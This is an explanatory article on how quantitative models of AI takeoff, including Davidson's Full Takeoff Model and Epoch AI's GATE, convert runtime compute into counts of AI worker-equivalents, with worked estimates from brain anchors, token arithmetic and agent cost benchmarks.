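# Converting runtime compute into AI workers in models of AI takeoff

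## What runtime compute does in a takeoff model

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast artificial intelligence could go from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it, and how much research and economic growth would speed up along the way. Modellers define the start and end of this period differently. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), measures the time between AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Its median estimate is about three years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts other milestones, including the full automation of coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

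Any model of AI takeoff needs an estimate of how much work AI does. Many convert the computing power available for running AI systems into an equivalent number of human workers, then use that number in a fairly ordinary model of an economy. If the conversion is off by a factor of ten, so is the estimated size of the AI workforce.

### Training once, running many times

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s and FLOP/year are rates of computing. Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to create a model. During training, the system processes data and adjusts its parameters, often trillions of numbers, until it performs well. Runtime compute, also called inference compute, is the computation the finished model uses each time it runs.

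Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built a model of AI investment, automation and growth. *GATE* (2025), the paper that presents it, treats training as a fixed cost and runtime compute as a variable cost, due with every use. The parameters that training produces are non-rival, meaning that any number of machines can use copies of them at the same time. A hospital that wants a hundred more radiologists has to find a hundred people who each went through medical school, whereas a firm can add a hundred copies of a model without further training, provided it has chips to run them on for as long as they work.

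Takeoff models treat training and runtime compute separately because, to a first approximation, training determines what AI can do and runtime compute determines how much of it gets done. The distinction is less clear in practice. Developers update models after release and deploy early versions while training continues, and extra runtime compute can make up, within limits, for a smaller training run.

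Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so modellers work with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Davidson gives the example that one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. *GATE* cites studies in which the computation needed to train a network to a fixed level of accuracy halved every 9 to 16 months. Figures for effective compute depend on the base year. Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, counts FLOP at the efficiency of 2020 software, while Epoch AI's model sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

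Both models apply a single software multiplier to training and running AI systems. This matters for counting workers because an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model doesn't necessarily halve the compute needed to run it.

### An economy made of tasks

The conversion turns compute into work, and economists who study automation often model the work of an economy or a research laboratory as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. *GATE* places these tasks on a line from 0 to 1, with simpler tasks nearer 0, and assumes AI can do every task up to some point on the line. Only people can do the tasks beyond that point. For a task that AI can do, labor is the number of people assigned to it plus the number of worker-equivalents. One worker-equivalent is the AI capacity that does as much of that task as one human worker, which Epoch AI calls a "digital worker".

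The tasks are complements, so extra output of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. It is below 1 in both models, so scarce tasks hold back total output.

Davidson considers a simplified case, without machinery or buildings, in which AI automates half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice the labor. As long as AI keeps up on its own half, output doubles. Adding more AIs raises output further, but the human tasks increasingly limit it. At Davidson's best guess for how strong that limit is, even unlimited AI labor raises output to only about eight times its original level. In general, if AI automates a share *x* of tasks and the elasticity of substitution is σ, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−*x*) and at most that number raised to the power 1/(1−σ).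 Davidson's value for σ works out to two thirds, so the power is 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

These ranges are wide, and where the economy falls within them depends on how many AIs are running. A takeoff model uses runtime compute to estimate that number.

### Performing a task and automating it

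Davidson distinguishes what AI is capable of from how much AI can be run. AI can "readily perform" a task if doing the engineering and changing the workflows would be profitable, and if organisations that prioritised this could finish within a year. AI can "readily automate" the task only if there is also enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it.

The full version of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, gives an extreme case in which an AI can perform 50% of cognitive tasks, but the world has only enough runtime compute for one copy. That copy could not automate 50% of the world's cognitive tasks. The report also gives the example of email. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI can replace people at this task only once it can write more than a billion comparable emails a day. The number of copies needed can also rise as automation proceeds, since people who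 no longer write emails may spend the time coding, and replacing the coders then takes more copies.

These percentages weight each task by the share of all 2020 earnings that people made while doing it. "Cognitive" is used broadly enough to include a plumber looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it, but not turning the wrench.

Both terms describe what AI could automate, whether or not it is actually deployed. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will take roughly three years to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to 100%. He guesses that actual deployment will take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, assuming that AI systems do what people intend. He expects deployment to take longer because new technologies spread slowly, workers and firms resist replacement, and people will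 hesitate to hand over decisions.

In Davidson's simulations, the limit is usually how capable the AIs are rather than how many can run. This result depends on an assumption about how much compute training requires. Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a world with enough chips for that training run could also run something like 10 trillion copies of the AI. If training required less compute, fewer copies could run when the AI was first trained. Davidson acknowledges that if the requirement were below about 1e28 FLOP, there might be too few copies to speed up research much.

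*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives quantity a larger role. It models AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI. Progress can raise the share of research tasks that AI can do, or the output AI gets from each unit of runtime compute on tasks it already does. If the chips supply only as much labor as a tenth of the human staff, automating every task raises research capacity by just a tenth, because the same small AI workforce spreads over more work. If AI labor is unlimited but covers only half the tasks, research capacity can rise only about sixfold at the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses.

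Older takeoff models combined all researchers into a single stock. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Few people believe this about students, and there is no obvious reason to believe it about copies of a weak AI model.

When Tadepalli fits the model to recent data, output per unit of compute is the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations. This conflicts with Davidson's finding less than it seems to, because Davidson asks whether there are enough copies to replace the people now doing a task while chip production continues, whereas Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips, which is a much harder test.

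### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

At each time step, the Full Takeoff Model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, which is software efficiency times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent, and converts this into the share of tasks AI can perform. In the best-guess setting, 1e32 FLOP (in 2020 terms) is enough for 20% of tasks and 1e36 is enough for all of them. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the three production functions at the model's core, which cover goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines capital, human labor, effective compute and the current level of automation, and their output determines the capital, compute and automation available at the next step. AI labor in research therefore improves chips and software, which leads to more AI labor. Investment follows rules that Davidson set by hand and calls "hacky".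 For instance, spending on AI starts growing faster when AI could automate about 6% of tasks, the point at which the world is supposed to "wake up" to AI's potential.

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has the same loop and borrows part of its treatment of automation from Davidson. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks and worker-equivalents, and a third turns those into output, part of which is reinvested. GATE differs in how it sets investment. Instead of following a hand-set rule, an imaginary planner chooses how much to consume and how much to put into chips, research and ordinary capital to get the most value from consumption over time. The planner also divides effective compute between training, which mainly widens the range of tasks AI can do (the "extensive margin"), and running, which mainly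 puts more digital workers on each of those tasks (the "intensive margin"). Epoch AI's announcement of the model states the assumption that any task can be automated with enough compute and innovation, so GATE can be used to work out what follows from that assumption but not to test it.

### From dollars to completed tasks

Both models contain the same chain. Dollars buy chips, which supply FLOP each year. Training uses some of these FLOP. The rest, adjusted for software, is runtime compute, and dividing it by the amount one worker-equivalent needs gives the number of workers. Those workers complete tasks, the tasks add to output, and some of the output buys more chips.

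The baseline in *GATE* is 1e18 FLOP/year per dollar, so 100 billion dollars (1e11) of AI chips provides 1e29 FLOP/year. The baseline comes from Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that performs around 1e15 FLOP/s, or roughly 3e22 FLOP over a year. *GATE* gives the chip's price as 30,000 dollars in one place and 40,000 in another, but both round to 1e18 FLOP/year per dollar. The purchase provides as much compute as about 3 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, so the purchase equals about a fifth of that stock.

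The figure of 1e29 is a peak, reached only if every chip runs at its rated speed every second of the year. It also requires the whole sum to be spent on chips at the price of a small order. *GATE* notes that large installations need cooling, power systems and fast connections between chips, and that very large purchases raise the price because the supply chain cannot expand quickly.

Newer hardware, by contrast, would raise the figure. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, averaged over all AI chips sold, has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. By the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's newer GB300 offered about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the H100 and the closely related H200 made up only about 1% of spending on AI chips. On paper, the same 100 billion dollars spent on GB300s would therefore have bought more than 2e29 FLOP/year.

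So 1e29 is a round number from the H100 era. It is good enough for this example because later steps are more uncertain. *GATE* allows a factor of ten either way on FLOP per dollar, but a factor of a hundred either way on the compute needed to replace one worker at even the easiest tasks. The model sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so the purchase also provides 1e29 *effective* FLOP/year at that date. If software efficiency later doubles, the same chips provide 2e29 effective FLOP/year.

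Turning this into a workforce takes several more steps, and their order matters. A modeller first defines what counts as one worker's worth of a task, then estimates the compute such a worker needs, which depends on the size of the model and on how far extra runtime compute can substitute for training. Only then is it useful to know how much of the 1e29 is left for running models after training. These steps give the workforce at a single moment. To follow it over time, the modeller has to add investment, then wear and obsolescence, then the cost of the people who install and supervise the systems or have to find other work. Whether AI labor behaves like ordinary capital should be considered last, because the answer depends on all of these.

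## Defining the worker-equivalent and writing the conversion

The 100 billion dollars of chips supply 1e29 FLOP/year. To convert that into a number of workers, a modeller has to define one worker as a brain's worth of computation, a person's output on a particular task, a person's hours, or a person's wage. The same chips can give very different numbers of workers depending on the definition.

### Choosing the unit

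The oldest approach equates a worker with the computation of a human brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg forecast human-level AI by estimating how many operations a brain performs each second and asking when computers would match it. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would happen in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040, while Kurzweil and Legg settled in about 2000 on the late 2020s. The project considers this a surprisingly good record, but predicting when AI will become capable is different from measuring how much work a chip does. A pocket calculator beats a brain at arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the computation. The brain unit also assumes that every task needs the same amount of computation, so the estimated workforce is the same size whether the AIs are sorting mail or designing chips.

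*GATE* defines a digital worker as a unit that produces as much as one human worker on a named task. This suits a model of production, which needs to track output. But the unit is specific to one task, so a modeller can't add a million email-writer equivalents to a million surgeon equivalents without first deciding how to weigh email against surgery.

Hours of skilled work are easier to add up. The modeller estimates how long people would have taken to do what the AI did, and divides by the hours in a working year. But cheap AI does things nobody would have paid a person to do. If it writes a thousand test scripts that no programmer would have bothered with, the count rises by the hours a programmer would have needed to write them, though the scripts may be worth very little.

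This unit differs from the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. It measures how difficult the work can be, not how much of it gets done. It is also hard to extrapolate. The AI Futures Project, which had used it to forecast the full automation of coding, wrote in a 2026 update that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that a single assumption about how the horizon grows could move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

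The remaining choice is to define a worker-equivalent by cost, as the amount of AI that one salary buys. At a salary of $50,000 a year, a budget of $100 billion then pays for two million workers by definition, even if the AI can't do the job. Cost is more useful for deciding which tasks to automate. In a technical note on catch-up growth from Coefficient Giving, a machine takes over a task once it can do it more cheaply than a person. That comparison already depends on how much compute the task takes, so it can't replace an estimate of that compute.

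### The conversion in GATE

GATE's conversion is one division, made separately for each automated task *i*:

Nᵢ = Cᵢ / Rᵢ

Cᵢ is the runtime compute assigned to the task, Rᵢ is the runtime compute that one worker-equivalent needs, and Nᵢ is the number of digital workers. Both amounts of compute are in effective FLOP per unit of time, so the units cancel. Suppose Rᵢ is 1e22 FLOP/year, a value chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. If all the chips in the example ran this one task at their rated speed, they would supply 1e29 / 1e22, or 10 million worker-equivalents.

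R depends on the task. GATE sets its minimum at

10^(γ₀ + γ₁·i)

where *i* is the task's place on GATE's line from 0 to 1. The parameter γ₀ fixes the requirement for the simplest task, and γ₁ is the number of orders of magnitude between the simplest and the hardest. With γ₀ = 20 and γ₁ = 4, again chosen for convenience, a worker-equivalent needs 1e20 FLOP/year at the easy end, 1e22 in the middle and 1e24 at the hard end. GATE raises R above this minimum when the model has had less training than the task calls for.

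In GATE, *i* also determines how much training a task requires, so tasks that require more training also take more compute to run. This is a reasonable assumption as a general tendency, but there will be exceptions. Some skills may take enormous training to acquire but very little compute to use.

In GATE, the labor on an automated task is Lᵢ + Nᵢ, where Lᵢ is the number of people and Nᵢ is the number of digital workers. The two are perfect substitutes within the task, so forty people and sixty digital workers do as much as a hundred of either.

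A plain sum of human and AI workers implies that adding a person to an automated task contributes no more than adding an amount R of compute, so no employer has a reason to pay that person more than the compute costs. It also leaves out any benefit from mixing the two, such as people and AI catching each other's mistakes.

An error in R produces an equally large error in N, so a requirement ten times too low gives ten times too many workers. The effect on output is smaller and depends on how scarce AI labor is. In Davidson's case of half the tasks automated, output doubles when AI labor equals human labor. Output rises to 4.6 times its original level with ten times as many AIs and 6.6 times with a hundred times as many, and it cannot exceed 8 times. A tenfold overcount therefore multiplies estimated output by about 2.3 when AI labor is scarce, but by only 1.4 when it is plentiful.

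The Full Takeoff Model feeds effective compute directly into its production functions, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists no stock of digital workers among their inputs. The number of AI copies matters when Davidson reports which tasks AI "could readily automate", and the simulation tracks the compute available for running AI to check that there are enough copies. An error in compute per worker would therefore change both how much AI adds to production in Davidson's results and the date on which the model records a milestone such as 20% automation. GATE has no such minimum, and its digital workers add to output however few they are.

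### Copies and thinking speed

Neither Nᵢ nor Rᵢ shows how fast an AI works. If the compute on a task doubles, GATE's output is the same whether the result is two AIs or one AI running twice as fast. The paper acknowledges that its measure of compute leaves out the distinction between serial and parallel work. This distinction hardly matters for answering customers' emails, but it matters a great deal for a research project in which each experiment depends on the last. A thousand copies would take longer to finish such a project than one worker running a thousand times faster.

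*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how many AI researchers a leading company could run in 2027. It counts copies and speed separately. Dean bases this part of the calculation on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data, because a language model has to load its parameters and its record of the preceding text for every new token (a word or piece of a word). One loaded model can process hundreds of separate streams of text at once, and each stream counts as a copy.

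Dean compares two ways to run a model with 10 trillion parameters on a thousand chips of a type expected in 2027. Running one instance of the model on each chip, with 440 streams per instance, gives 440,000 copies that each produce 45 tokens a second. Spreading each instance over ten chips, with only ten streams per instance, gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. A formula that starts from the chips' rated FLOP doesn't account for this drop in output.

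For early 2027, Dean guesses at a compromise of about 300,000 copies running at 20 times human thinking speed, using 6% of the company's compute. That is 300,000 workers if we count only copies, or 6 million if we multiply by speed. It rises to about 26 million if we also account for working hours, since a person works about 2,000 hours a year and a copy can run for all 8,760. The largest figure also assumes that a word of AI thought achieves as much as a word of human thought.

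Dean's projections for the rest of the year show how little the number of copies may reveal:

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, per copy | Parameters | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 4x |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 10x |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 50x |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 2,000x |

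From the first quarter to the last, the number of copies multiplied by their speed rises less than fourfold, while the research speed-up rises five-hundredfold. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that each copy becomes a much better researcher. Treating the copies column as the size of the AI workforce would therefore miss most of what the scenario predicts. These numbers come from a scenario, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

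### How the AI Futures Model counts

The AI Futures Model begins much as GATE does. On each coding task, it adds human labor to AI labor, which is the compute assigned to the task multiplied by a productivity factor. That factor is equivalent to 1/R. It is zero until AI can do the task and then rises as models improve, whereas GATE's minimum R stays fixed in effective FLOP. The AI Futures Model therefore has an additional way for the AI workforce to grow.

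Unlike GATE, the model then raises the combined coding labor to a power, by default about 0.5, to reflect how poorly parallel work substitutes for speed, so a thousand times as much coding labor counts as only about 32 times as much (the square root of 1,000). If the same exponent applies to the number of Dean's copies but not to their speed, the 1,000 fast copies achieve about 40% more than the 440,000 slow ones, even though they produce only about a fifteenth as much text. The exponent is a rough judgment, and a project that splits easily into independent pieces would favor the larger group.

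Coding labor then combines with the compute used for experiments, which further limits how much that labor can contribute. METR's simpler model has a comparable limit: across its range of values, a thousandfold increase in research labor, with compute held constant, multiplies research output by 2 to 11. If a takeoff model let research grow in proportion to N, output would rise a thousandfold instead, and the model would produce runaway software progress almost as soon as AI could do the work.

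METR's model also converts compute into labor, setting the AI labor on each automated task equal to effective compute divided by the share of tasks automated. But METR assumes that AI is never the bottleneck on a task it can do, so only the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress. Labor on those tasks rises by the factor 1/(1−*x*) from the earlier formula, or a hundredfold at 99% automation. An error in compute per worker therefore cannot affect the forecast. This makes the model more robust if there are enough chips, but the model cannot be used to detect a shortage.

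The AI Futures Project's 2026 update relies mainly on "coding uplift", a measure that doesn't require counting copies. It is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. The corresponding milestone is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts current uplift at 2x and expects the milestone at about 20x, while the full model's median is 32x. This difference shifts the date by only about four months. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, uplift reaches 20x in about 21 months and 32x in about 25.

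Measuring uplift today is harder. The update cites a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The update also cites a survey of Anthropic staff in which the average answer was 4x, which the forecasters suspect is too high.

Uplift is also hard to convert back into a headcount. Suppose AI doubles the output of 100 engineers. If it does this by adding parallel labor, it is worth another 100 engineers. If it makes each of them twice as fast, with an exponent of 0.5 it would take 400 ordinary engineers to match them, so the AI is worth 300.

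### Hours, quality and averages

Even if an AI works at human pace, a modeller who equates its full year of continuous running with one employee's working year will undercount worker-equivalents. Suppose the AI uses 1e22 FLOP over that year. It does the work of about 4.4 people in that time, so R for one person's annual output is only about 2.3e21 FLOP, and the example's chips supply 44 million worker-equivalents instead of 10 million.

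If effective runtime compute grows tenfold a year, such a mistake makes the modeled AI workforce reach each size about eight months late, but the curve otherwise looks normal. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE suggests changing the parameters slightly when a result looks odd, to see whether the solver is at fault. That check wouldn't catch this mistake, because the result wouldn't look odd. The full factor of 4.4 also requires useful work at every hour. An AI receptionist has few callers at 3 a.m., so running the chips all night helps only if there is other work for them.

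Differences in quality are a bigger problem, because they undermine the sum Lᵢ + Nᵢ. For example, one office worker might be able to write one report a day, or check an AI's draft in a quarter of a day. With ten digital workers, the formula gives eleven reports a day, but if every draft needs checking, the office produces only four, and buying more chips doesn't help. The model's output on this task keeps growing as chips are added, when real output would have stalled. A modeller could instead require AI output good enough to need no checking, but going from good to near-perfect accuracy can take orders of magnitude more compute, so R would have to be much higher. GATE's default setting lets people leave automated tasks immediately, so calling the task automated too early also moves the reviewers to other work and raises output there too soon.

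Averaging across tasks can cause errors even if every individual R is correct. The illustrative values above run from 1e20 FLOP/year for the easiest task to 1e24 for the hardest, so the example's chips could supply a billion worker-equivalents on the easiest task or 100,000 on the hardest. The middle task gives 10 million, which is too high if AI does every task and the chips have to staff them all equally, because the hardest tasks use most of the compute. The average requirement is then about 1.1e23, and the chips support only about 920,000 workers. A planner who can put fewer AIs on the compute-heavy tasks gets more output from the same chips. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is two thirds, that output equals what about 3.3 million workers spread evenly across the tasks would produce, which is a third of the middle task's figure.

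Using the middle task's R throughout would also make the modeled takeoff start too slowly and finish too fast. Early on, when AI does only the easy tasks, the true requirement is lower than the one in the model, so the simulated workforce is too small. Once AI reaches the hard tasks, the true requirement is higher, so the simulated workforce is too large.

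## Estimating how much compute one worker-equivalent needs

The last section used round numbers for R to keep the arithmetic easy. Published estimates for a capable general worker range from about 2e13 to about 3e16 FLOP/s, so the 1e29 FLOP/year in the example could support between 100,000 and 160 million workers, depending on the estimate. Modellers have derived these figures from the human brain, from judgments about how demanding different tasks are, and from the arithmetic a language model does for each token. The cost of work that AI agents did in 2025 and 2026 provides a check on these estimates.

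### The brain anchor

A human brain can do every cognitive task that people do, so a computer with the same processing power should be powerful enough to do them too, given the right software. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the processing power required.

The "mechanistic" method counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. For example, if 1e14 synapses (the connections between nerve cells) each pass on one signal a second, and modelling each signal takes ten operations, the total is 1e15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible on this method, and considers the arguments for lower numbers somewhat stronger.

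The "functional" method takes the compute artificial systems need to approximate what one part of the brain does, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain. The "limit" method uses physics to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle says that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the energy available to the brain limits how much computing it can do. The "communication" method bases its estimate on how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith mentions it mainly to encourage further work.

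Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Over a year (about 31.5 million seconds), 1e15 FLOP/s comes to roughly 3e22 FLOP. If each brain-equivalent needs 1e15 FLOP/s, the chips in the example could run about 3.2 million of them. At 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s, the ends of the mechanistic range, they could run 320 million and 32,000. At 1e21 FLOP/s, the whole $100 billion purchase could run about three.

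The brain figure has a wide range, but its more basic problem as an estimate of R is that all four methods look for an amount of computing that would be enough. None finds the minimum, which is far lower for some tasks, such as arithmetic. Carlsmith also assumes that memory and data transfer never limit the computer, but they do limit real chips. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower estimates.

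### The values in takeoff models

Davidson assumes that an AI able to do any cognitive task needs 1e16 FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms, ten times Carlsmith's central figure. Using this requirement unadjusted gives 320,000 workers in the example, but the example assumes 2025 software. If one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software, as in Davidson's illustration, the count rises to 3.2 million, the same as with the brain anchor. If software efficiency doubles only every two and a half years, a rate Davidson uses elsewhere and calls conservative, it improves fourfold in five years, and the count is 1.3 million. Ignoring the base year of the 1e16 figure can therefore make the count too low by a factor of ten.

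Davidson's own conclusions hardly depend on how much compute each copy needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, the world in his best-guess scenario could still run 100 billion copies, about twelve for every person alive, instead of 10 trillion.

*GATE* sets the default for the easiest task at 1e15 FLOP/*year*, based on optical character recognition, one of the first tasks that neural networks automated. LeNet-4, an early network for this task, needed 260,000 multiplications and additions to recognise a character. Epoch AI rounds this up to a million FLOP and assumes 20 characters a second, about the pace of silent reading. That makes 2e7 FLOP/s, or 6e14 FLOP/year, which Epoch AI rounds up to 1e15.

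For the hardest task, Epoch AI starts from Carlsmith's 3e22 FLOP/year and adds a margin of one to two orders of magnitude, because the brain is highly efficient, to get 1e24 FLOP/year. In the formula from the last section, γ₀ is therefore 15 and γ₁ is 9. These values give the minimum compute required, which assumes the developer has trained the model to use as little compute as possible when it runs.

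The chips in the example could supply 100 trillion worker-equivalents for character recognition, or 100,000 for the hardest task. The world has nowhere near enough text to occupy 100 trillion workers, so compute doesn't limit the easiest work. If every task had the same number of workers, the chips could support about 2.1 million in total, because the average requirement is about 4.8e22 FLOP/year. The hardest tenth of tasks would use 87% of the compute. GATE's estimate for a fully automated economy therefore depends almost entirely on the top end of its range, which spans nine orders of magnitude. That top end is the brain anchor with a margin added.

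The estimate for the hardest task is uncertain by a factor of a hundred in either direction. At 1e22 FLOP/year per worker, the example's chips would support 10 million workers on that task, and at 1e26 only 1,000. The estimates for tasks between the two ends have even less support. Epoch AI bases the two ends on evidence and joins them with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but bookkeeping or nursing may need more or less compute than the line implies.

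### Counting tokens

For language models it is possible to work out the computation directly. To process one token, a model does one multiplication and one addition for nearly every parameter it uses, so the cost is about two FLOP per parameter. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and only these "active" parameters count. This gives

R = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second / utilisation

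Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves on this arithmetic. It is usually well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Larger models generally need more compute per token because they have more active parameters.

A model with 1e11 active parameters, producing 100 tokens a second, needs 2e13 FLOP/s at full utilisation. This is one-fiftieth of the brain anchor and gives 160 million workers in the example. At 20% utilisation, the requirement rises to 1e14 FLOP/s and the count falls to 32 million. The brain-based count also assumes full utilisation, and the same correction lowers it to about 630,000, so the gap between the two methods is still fiftyfold.

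In October 2025, Epoch AI used this approach to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. It guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, and that utilisation was between 5% and 30%. On those assumptions, OpenAI's compute for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from usage gave a similar figure of about 20 trillion tokens a day, based on ChatGPT sending about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for other customers.

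Converting tokens into workers is harder, because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a person's working day. Epoch AI estimates this in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, which it puts at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second uses METR software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for such a task, so an eight-hour day equals 800,000 to 8 million tokens. The first estimate gives OpenAI about 80 million workers, and the second gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The rate of 100 tokens a second used above is consistent with the second estimate. Using the speed of thought instead would lower the rate to about 8 tokens a second and give twelve times as many workers.

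Epoch AI combines the two into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The purchase in the example is 6.6 times as large as OpenAI's running capacity was then, so the same method gives about 46 million workers for the purchase, with an interval from 2.6 million to 2 billion. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal website, assumes 100 tokens a second per worker during working hours, close to the pace implied by Epoch AI's median, but estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods starts from what customers pay AI companies rather than from the number of chips, so similar assumptions about each worker can still lead to different totals.

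Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's compute by the brain anchor and got about 100,000 workers. It calls this 500 times smaller than its own token-based estimate, though the two published figures differ by a factor of about 70. Part of that 70-fold gap arises because the brain-based estimate counts workers that run around the clock, while the token-based one assumes an eight-hour day. With equal hours, the gap is about twentyfold.

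The token method measures how much text a model can process but not whether its answers are right, a problem the brain anchor doesn't have. A million tokens take the same compute whether the answer is right or wrong, so the number of tokens per task has to come from tasks the model completes successfully.

### What finished work costs

Suppose an attempt at a task costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If each new attempt has the same chance, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average and costs *c*/*p*. METR (2026) includes this measure, called "cost-of-pass", in a review of ways to compare agents with people. The same correction applies to R, so an agent that succeeds half the time needs twice the compute per worker-equivalent. The formula assumes that someone can tell a success from a failure, and it leaves out the resources needed for checking. It also assumes that attempts fail at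 random. If the model cannot do a task at all, repeated attempts add cost without producing a success.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. Five AI agents, each a language model combined with software for running programs and searching the web, worked on the problems without human hints. Each agent made one attempt at the full set, with no limit on spending and eight hours for most problems. Dividing the total costs by the number of correct answers gives the last column:

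| Model in the agent | Solved, out of 50 | Tokens per problem | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.7 million | $2.33 | $2.37 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46 | 4.2 million | $4.81 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 12.1 million | $1.90 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 20.5 million | $0.75 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 19.4 million | $6.23 | $14.84 |

These costs use the prices that developers charge for access to their models, although the researchers ran GLM on a cheaper subscription. At $120 an hour, a typical rate for a software engineer, an expert's day would cost $960, or about 400 times what Astra cost per solution. DeepSeek used 27 times as many tokens as Astra but cost a third as much, so a token count is of little use without the size of the model. DeepSeek was also the cheapest per solved problem, but it left 23 problems unsolved, and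 the experiment doesn't show whether further attempts would have solved them.

To get R from these results, a modeller has to convert tokens or dollars into computation. About 90% of Astra's tokens were earlier text whose intermediate results the system had stored and could reuse, which leaves about 79,000 newly processed tokens per solved problem. If Astra had 1e11 active parameters and ran at 20% utilisation, both illustrative assumptions, a solution would take 8e16 FLOP of chip capacity. If an H100 rents for an illustrative $2 an hour, the $2.37 cost of a solution buys 71 minutes, or about 4e18 FLOP, which is over 50 times the token-based estimate. Astra may be much larger than assumed, and the price also has to cover the provider's profit and the storage and reuse of earlier text.

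Even the higher figure is about a seventh of the brain anchor, which is 2.9e19 FLOP for an eight-hour day. With 250 working days a year, the example's chips could do the work of 94 million experts on the higher figure and 5 billion on the lower one, against 14 million on the brain anchor. The two larger counts apply only to well-posed calculations of this kind, which Chandra and colleagues describe as "turn-the-crank" problems because they apply known techniques to extend an existing result. In their experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting questions or changing direction when a problem proves too hard. The counts also depend on which human the AI replaces. Specialists in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer than a day for the same calculation, so the chips could do the work of more of them.

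Less clearly defined work costs more. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on end-to-end physics research. The average run with GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting cost $26.91, more than eleven times the model's cost per attempt in TheoPhysEval. The median was $15.24, but a few expensive runs raised the average, with one in twenty costing more than about $90. Total compute depends on the average, so using the median would underestimate it by over 40%.

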